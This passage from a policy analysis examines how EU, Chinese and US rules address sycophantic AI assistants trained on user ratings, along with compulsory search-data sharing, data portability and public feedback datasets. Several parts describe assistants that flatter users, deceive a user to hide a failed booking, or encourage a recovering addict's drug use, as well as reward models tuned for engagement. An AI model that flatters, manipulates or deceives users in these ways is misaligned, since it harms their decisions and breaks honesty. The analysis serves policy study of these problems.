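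These conditions leave out a lot, as the simulations by Williams and colleagues show. An assistant that encouraged a chef in recovery to take heroin might well meet the conditions. An assistant that hid a failed booking by talking a user out of a film festival deceived him, but missing a film is not significant harm. The bakery owner's case is harder because losing her savings would be significant, but a regulator would have to show that praise appreciably impaired her judgement and that she wouldn't have signed the lease without it.

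The Act's wording on manipulation covers effects as well as aims, and according to its preamble, the provider need not have intended the harm. But the word "purposefully" leaves room for argument about whether the wording covers a model that picked up a manipulative habit from ratings without anyone noticing.

Loneliness and gullibility are not on the list of vulnerabilities either. A court might accept that some lonely users are in a vulnerable social situation, but liking the colour red, one of the cues that the simulated models learned to target, would be unlikely to count.

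The ban applies to large and small companies alike, so it does little to reduce the leader's data advantage. It might do more where manipulation keeps users coming back.

### The duty to control feedback loops

Article 15 of the same Act comes closest to regulating the feedback loop. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, and must take measures against any such loop.

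That describes the problem well, since flattery can change what users ask and how they rate the answers. But the Act's high-risk category is limited to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, so the duty doesn't generally cover a chatbot that gives business or personal advice. It is also unclear whether a model that its developer retrains and releases every few weeks "continues to learn", or whether each release is a new system.

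The duty is not yet in force. The part of the Digital Omnibus that deals with the AI Act became law in July 2026, and ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* calls it the first major revision to how the EU implements the Act. The National Law Review reported that month that the new law postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

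### Companion chatbots in China and the United States

China's measures on human-like services cover flattery more directly. They forbid providers from pleasing users excessively in a way that makes users dependent and damages their real relationships. They also forbid psychological manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Another article bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or cause addiction.

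The article on goals is unusual because it applies to a company's choice of what to optimise, even before anyone has been harmed, but it leaves a large gap. Chai's reward models predicted whether a user would keep talking. A Chinese company that trained on the same signal could say that its goal was users' enjoyment, and a regulator would need the company's internal documents to argue otherwise.

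Fines under the measures are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone has been harmed. A better deterrent is the authorities' power to stop a service from registering new users or order it to close. App stores must also act against apps that break the rules.

American state laws mostly don't regulate flattery by AI assistants. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and disclosure, adds extra protection for minors, and lets people sue if they are harmed. An earlier version of the Californian bill would also have required operators to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps gamblers playing slot machines.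 Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compares the American and Chinese approaches in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026). In Xin's account, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and let people decide how close to get to a chatbot, so the state intervenes only for dangers such as suicide, while Chinese regulators assume that users are vulnerable and want developers to build social values into the product. An advantage of the American approach is that officials don't decide which relationships are healthy. China's measures, for instance, require training data to conform to "socialist core values". But a reminder every three hours doesn't change the reward that trained a chatbot to flatter users.

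State attorneys general have gone further than the companion laws. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about sycophantic and delusional outputs. They warned that these outputs might already break state laws, and asked for safety tests and independent audits, with auditors free to publish their findings without the company's approval. The letter created no new duties, but attorneys general can investigate and sue under existing consumer protection laws. For example, 42 attorneys general later demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and retention.

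### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In the Commission's template for this summary, developers must state whether they trained on data from users' interactions with the model or with their other services. They can answer truthfully without revealing whether they trained the model to predict the text of those conversations or to earn more thumbs-up ratings.

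Developers must also keep technical documentation covering what the model is designed to optimise for, and show it to the EU's AI Office on request. The Office could learn a good deal about user signals from this documentation, but the public doesn't see it. Because the documentation describes the model, it need not cover how the company uses return visits to choose between two finished versions.

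In China, companion services must send the authorities a safety assessment when they launch, when new technology changes them significantly, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how they process training data and how long people use the service. It too goes to regulators rather than the public, and reward weights aren't listed among its required contents.

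None of these rules requires a developer to publish which user signals it rewards, how heavily it rewards them, or the results of the tests behind a release. They also do not give independent researchers the access they would need to find out.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers keep a public document explaining what a system optimises and why, and update it as the system changes. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems, and requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data. A stronger rule for assistants could follow these models, with developers publishing some of the information and giving the rest to auditors.

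| Information | Recipient | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Which user signals affect training, release and the choice of model for each request | Public | Users can decide whether to rate answers |
| Sycophancy scores for each release, on tests the company did not choose | Public | Anyone can follow changes between versions |
| Weight of each reward and the spread of its scores | Auditors | They can estimate how strongly ratings affect the model |
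| Results of A/B tests, including rejected candidates | Auditors | They can check whether a more flattering version won |
| Copies of the model trained with and without user ratings | Auditors | They can measure what the ratings caused |

The measure in the last row would be expensive because it means training a model twice. A regulator could require it only for large changes, such as when OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o.

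Disclosing reward weights would save competitors some trial and error, which would help newcomers a little, but it would not give them the data they need. Meta published the weights of its heart reward, for example, and a rival that reads them still has no heart reactions to train on. The objection that the weights are trade secrets is therefore weaker than it sounds. A better reason for secrecy is that companies could use a detailed recipe for keeping people talking to build a more addictive companion. This supports showing the details to auditors in confidence, as in the table.

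Disclosure could also make feedback easier to manipulate. A seller that knew thumbs-up ratings counted heavily could pay people to upvote answers that recommend its products, and *LLM Hypnosis* found that ordinary users can change a model through feedback. But users can already see the rating buttons, so naming the signals would reveal little. The exact weights and the filters against fake ratings would be more useful to someone faking feedback, and only auditors need to see those.

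Developers can also game the process by training a model to pass a published test. Auditors would have to keep some tests private and change them regularly, as Parikh's results with questions ending in "right?" suggest. They would also need staff and computing power, and a small company could struggle to pay its share of the cost. China's user thresholds suggest one way to limit that cost, which is to apply a disclosure rule in full only above a certain number of users. Above that number, even a rare harmful behaviour affects many people, and any advantage from usage data is likely to be largest.

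## Sharing usage data with rivals and the public

Disclosure rules would leave users' ratings with the company that collected them. Authorities in the EU and the US have gone further with Google, ordering it to give competitors records of what people search for and click on. Both orders cover only search data, and no authority appears to have required the provider of an AI assistant to share its users' ratings or conversations with rivals.

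### What Google has to share in Europe

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms, requires Google to offer rival search engines four kinds of data on fair terms. Google has had to comply since March 2024, but the European Commission concluded that its offer was of little use. On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted a decision setting out what Google must do. Such decisions are binding but do not involve fines, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), which also covers a second decision about phones.

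The table summarises the requirements as PPC Land describes them.

| Data | What Google must share |
|---|---|
| Query | What the user typed, any corrected or suggested version, and the language, type of device and approximate location |
| View | The links and other features on the results page |
| Ranking | The position of each item on the page |
| Click | What the user clicked, in what order and for how long, as well as scrolling and hovering |

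Google must share the user behaviour it records, but it doesn't have to share its algorithms or explain how it interprets that behaviour, so each rival has to choose its own rule for turning behaviour into a score. For example, the Commission notes that a long stay on the results page can be the best sign that a direct answer satisfied the user. A long stay could also mean that the user was confused, as could a long conversation with an assistant.

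Google argued that chatbots don't qualify as search engines because people also use them for other purposes and they can't take a user to a named website. The Commission replied that the legal definition covers any service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject, whatever form the results take. In a chatbot with web access, a language model writes the answer, but a separate component finds the pages and works like an ordinary search engine.

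A chatbot company may use the data to improve how its assistant finds current information. It may not use the data to train the general-purpose model behind the assistant, build advertising profiles or systematically copy Google's results, according to the European Commission.

Applicants need at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. They must also have offered search there for two years or, if newer, have raised more than €50 million. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* objects that these requirements shut out good newcomers with little money. It also questions why Google should assess whether a foreign state's control over an applicant poses a security risk, a judgement that governments normally make.

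### The earlier offer and the new terms

Google had been selling a search dataset since March 2024. Only one company took a licence, and it acquired just a small sample.

| | Google's earlier offer | The Commission's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Unique queries removed for being rare | 90–100% | 10–20% |
| Form of the data | Quarterly totals | Individual searches, in daily batches |
| Age on delivery | 4.5 months on average | At least 7 days |
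| Location | Country | Region, where enough people searched |
| Longest access | 3 years | 5 years |
| Price | Based on similar commercial products | Based on the cost of sharing |

The difference in the first row comes from how each side defines a rare query. Google kept a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. The Commission's test instead requires each word, name or number in the query to have appeared in searches by more than 50 signed-in users in Europe. Suppose the bakery owner lives in Ghent and searches for "sourdough bakery lease deposit Ghent". She may be the only person ever to type that phrase, so Google's rule would delete it. The Commission's rule would probably keep it, because plenty of people use each of the words.

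Klein and colleagues found in their experiment with Cliqz that a small search engine most needs more data for rare queries. Google's method therefore removed most of the data that would have been useful to a rival.

Under the old price list, a company with less than €500 million in European search revenue paid about €3.3 million for one quarter's full dataset, although the smallest companies later got a lower rate. Under the decision, Google may charge the extra cost of preparing and delivering the data, plus a limited return on the capital this requires. It may add a margin in exceptional cases, such as when the buyer is a very large company.

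Wolters Kluwer points out that at low prices Google will earn so little from its data that it is better off delaying or supplying poor-quality data. It contrasts this with patent owners who must license to rivals and are tempted to overcharge. The decision provides no temporary access while the price is being settled.

Recipients must keep the data apart from their other records and delete them after 13 months, and must not try to identify anyone. An independent auditor checks their safeguards before they receive anything, again within six months, and then every year. A company that trains a model on the data must test that the model doesn't reproduce the data in a way that could expose users. Sharing is due to start in January 2027.

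### The privacy dispute

In 2006 the internet company AOL published a large set of searches with users' names replaced by numbers. All of one person's searches carried the same number, so journalists could read them together, learn where that person lived and what worried them, and in some cases identify them.

The Commission's rules are meant to prevent such profiles. Google must remove account details, internet addresses and exact times, and delete unusually long queries. Each remaining search must come from a group of at least 1,000 users who share a language, device type and location. At most three closely related searches by the same person may stay linked.

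Google says this is not enough. In April 2026 it told journalists that, under the Commission's draft rules, its security team had linked searches, including some about pregnancy, to named people in less than two hours. The Commission replied that Google's testing had lasted at least two months and used 10 to 15 engineers, who faced none of the security controls required of recipients. It argued that Google had picked the worst cases and had not shown that an attacker could reliably find a chosen person or identify large numbers of people. After the draft, the Commission raised the minimum group size from 50 to 1,000.

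The Commission's evidence also has weaknesses. Its outside experts tried to work out which searches came from the same person. For searches on similar topics, their success rate was as low as 10% in a group of 1,000 queries. But for very similar queries in a group of 5,000, their report gave the rate as 20% when it was actually about 50%. The Commission called this a clerical error that did not affect the findings.

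A gap remains, according to Wolters Kluwer, because a query made entirely of common words can still be unique. If only one person in Ghent is opening a sourdough bakery, a neighbour who saw the search could guess who typed it. Google argues that data must be fully anonymous before they leave its computers. The Commission accepts a small remaining risk and relies on contracts and audits to reduce it further. Whether EU privacy law allows this is unsettled.

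The privacy objection to sharing the data needs an answer, even though Google has an obvious interest in keeping it and confirmed that it had paid several respondents to the Commission's public consultation. A leak can't be undone, even if a contract allows a company to be penalised for identifying someone.

Google appealed to the EU's General Court on 29 September 2026. It complains that users neither know about the sharing nor have consented to it (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). A Google executive also said that the recipients would typically not be European, so the order would do little for European competition (quoted in Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026). Google has asked the court to suspend the order during the appeal (The News International, *Google challenges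 EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*, 2026). Unless the court agrees, Google must meet the January deadline or risk fines of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

### The American judgment

A US federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) summarises the court's reasoning. Being the default brought users to Google. Their data improved its search results, and their clicks on adverts paid for the next round of deals. Rivals had too few users to catch up. The court therefore treated Google's lead in data as partly a result of the illegal conduct, and in September 2025 it ordered Google to share some of the data.

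Only a "qualified competitor" can receive them. Such a company has to meet privacy and security standards and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or against it. Developers of AI assistants can qualify. They can obtain:

- a single copy of certain data from Google's index of web pages, to help them start building their own
- the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed, two systems that Google uses to rank results, including what people searched for, what they saw and what they clicked
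- Google's search results to show to their own users for five years, for at most 40% of queries in the first year and fewer after that
- Google's text adverts for five years

Google supplies the data at marginal cost, the extra cost of providing them. The American remedy is more generous than the European one in one respect, because it lets a rival show Google's results while it builds a search engine. In Europe, recipients get fresh data every day but have to produce their own results from the start.

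The case also suggests that data alone may not be enough. Neeva, a search engine start-up, built its own index and could answer 60% of queries without help. It still closed within four years, which the court blamed partly on its lack of access to the best ways of reaching users. Allcott and colleagues similarly thought that Bing would gain few users from having Google's data. Yet the court let Google continue to pay for default positions, as long as the deals are not exclusive and partners can change the default every year, because it feared that a ban would hurt the companies receiving the money.

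Both sides have appealed. The government wants the payments banned. Google argues that it succeeded by offering a better product, which it says can never break antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). It also argues that the court should have limited its remedy to the market share gained illegally, and should not have extended data sharing to AI companies. The government replies that nobody can measure the illegally gained share precisely, and that the same appeals court has previously upheld remedies covering newer technology.

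As of the government's brief of 21 October 2026, the court had not scheduled oral argument. Both sides asked the court to prioritise the appeals and hear them as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so the appeals were still undecided in the first days of December. The two sides also disagree about what the existing order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that officials are demanding more than the trial court intended.

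### Extending the idea to assistants

Under the European decision, Google must share searches made in AI Mode, its chatbot-like search page, but only the first query of each session. The Commission also regards the Gemini assistant as a way of using Google Search, but has left the sharing of Gemini's data to later talks. A US court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, but only as evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers.

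If an authority ordered a leading provider to share its ratings, rivals would receive the same bias toward flattery. In the basic bakery example, one round of training on users' ratings raised flattery from 10% to 59%. A rival that trained a similar model on those ratings in the same way would get the same result. Users who are tired of flattery can currently switch to an assistant that behaves differently, but shared ratings would make the assistants more alike.

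Users' ratings would be safer to share with information that lets the recipient judge them. The full conversation would show whether the user had stated a false belief that the assistant then confirmed. If the assistant had praised a user's plan for a bakery, a later report would show whether the bakery survived. An accountant could also check a sample of the business plans the assistant praised, so that recipients could estimate how often users gave a thumbs-up to bad advice.

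Privacy makes it harder to share assistant conversations than search data. Suppose one word in 200 is too rare to pass the Commission's test. About 98% of five-word searches would pass, but only 37% of 200-word messages, and those would tend to be the least specific. Following up on advice also requires linking what a user said in March to what happened to her in September, which the European rules forbid. The provider could make the link itself and share only a label, such as "the user later regretted this", but rivals would then have to trust the labels, or an auditor would have to check them.

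Sharing usage data could also weaken one incentive to flatter users. In the earlier example, the company profited from prolonging a conversation only if it valued an hour of data at more than 1 cent. Data that every rival also receives might be worth less than that.

### When compulsory sharing hurts customers

In Hagiu and Wright's model of data-enabled learning, compulsory sharing can leave customers worse off. Companies offer low prices partly to win customers' data, and they have less reason to do so if they must share it.

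A simple case of their model shows when this happens. Two companies, A and B, have products that cost nothing to supply. Each product is worth 1 per period to customers, rising to 2 once the company has learned from serving them for one period. The weight on the next period, δ, is 0.9. The table gives customers' total benefit over time, minus what they pay.

| Starting position | No sharing | A must share with B |
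|---|---|---|
| Neither company has learned | 19 | 10 |
| Only A has learned | 10 | 20 |

In the first row without sharing, whichever company wins the first period will have the better product and can charge 1 in every later period. Those later charges are worth 9 today, so both companies are willing to subsidise customers by up to 9. If A has to share, it gains no lead by winning and offers no subsidy. B can then win without offering a subsidy, and customers lose nearly half their benefit.

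In the second row, without sharing, A charges 1 because its product is better. B won't spend money to catch up, because competition would eliminate both companies' profits if their products were equally good. Sharing makes the products equal at once, so the price falls to zero and customers get twice as much.

Sharing therefore helps most where one company is far ahead, as Google is in search. It does the most harm where companies are closely matched and only one of them has to share. In the first row, customers would get 19 if both companies had to share, the same as without a rule. Leading general-purpose assistants are much closer to each other than search engines are, and their free plans resemble the subsidies in the model. Ordering only one of them to share its data could make those plans less generous.

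If companies compete for data by flattering people rather than by cutting prices, however, customers may lose little when that competition weakens.

### Letting users take their history with them

Users can also move their own data to a rival assistant. This would make it easier to leave an assistant that has a lot of information about them, but it wouldn't give the rival the ratings that the market leader has collected from all its users.

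In the earlier example, a rival with a better model still served the bakery owner worse than her old assistant for the first 28 conversations, because it knew nothing about her. If she could transfer about three-quarters of the value of the old assistant's memory, the rival would match the old assistant from the first day. Users therefore don't need a perfect copy of the memory when the new assistant is better in other ways.

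ChatGPT and Claude both let users download past conversations, and Claude can import memories copied from another assistant. The GDPR gives people the right to obtain data they have provided in machine-readable form, and to have it sent directly to another company where that is technically feasible. This right applies only if the company processes the data by consent or under a contract, and regulators' guidance excludes conclusions the company has drawn about the person. The bakery owner could take her messages about the lease, but perhaps not a note that she responds well to encouragement.

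Leaving such notes behind may not be a bad thing. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a short profile of the user made most models agree with her more when she was wrong. An assistant that imports all the notes could end up flattering her as the old one did. A good transfer tool would let her read the notes and choose which to keep, such as those about her nut allergy and her suppliers' names.

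Transfers also carry privacy risks. Conversations contain secrets about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to a transfer, and anyone who breaks into an account could download years of conversations. Companies also have reasons to reward people for sharing their history. Schwartz mentions a June 2026 order that lets users send their search data to authorised outside companies, including rewards platforms and firms that offer discount codes. Similar offers for chat histories would probably attract people who needed the money, whatever their conversations contained.

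### Public collections of feedback

Volunteers can also share their conversations with the public. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave people free access to ChatGPT's models through a public website if they agreed to have their conversations published. This produced a collection of about a million conversations, from which the *WildFeedback* project later took its preference examples.

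*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024), by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, describes a collection that combines existing sets of conversations with ones that people donate through a browser extension. The extension works with many assistants. Users can rate single answers or whole conversations, and can delete anything private before it leaves their computer. At the time of the paper, the whole collection had more than two million conversations.

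These collections are small compared with the millions of choices between answers that OpenAI was collecting from ChatGPT users every day in 2025. Public conversations also go out of date, and most of those in *WildChat* are with models that OpenAI has since replaced. They are more useful for research and building tests than for training, since a test of how assistants respond to a false belief needs only thousands of conversations.

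*The Future of Open Human Feedback* (2024), by Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, examines how such a collection could keep growing. It draws on open-source software and volunteer science, where people contribute more readily if they get something back. It mainly proposes building specialised models whose users contribute feedback to a common pool and benefit as the models improve. A group of bakers, for example, might correct an assistant's advice on flour and leases because they would use the next version themselves. Their corrections would probably be better informed than a thumbs-up from somebody who has never run a bakery.

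Training on public ratings is still a deployment feedback loop, and it can reward flattery just as training on private ratings can. But outsiders can examine public ratings. Researchers could have experts recheck a sample, measure how strongly users favoured agreement, and publish a correction that every developer could use. However, anyone can contribute ratings, including a company that wants assistants to recommend its products.

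Privacy limits what such collections can hold. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues studied *WildChat* conversations and found personally identifiable details in 48% of those about translation and 16% of those about editing code. People had probably pasted in letters or files without thinking that they were disclosing personal information. Software that looks for names and numbers also misses sensitive subjects, such as someone's drug use. The European search rules limit who receives the data and for how long, but nobody can recall the copies of a conversation once it is public.
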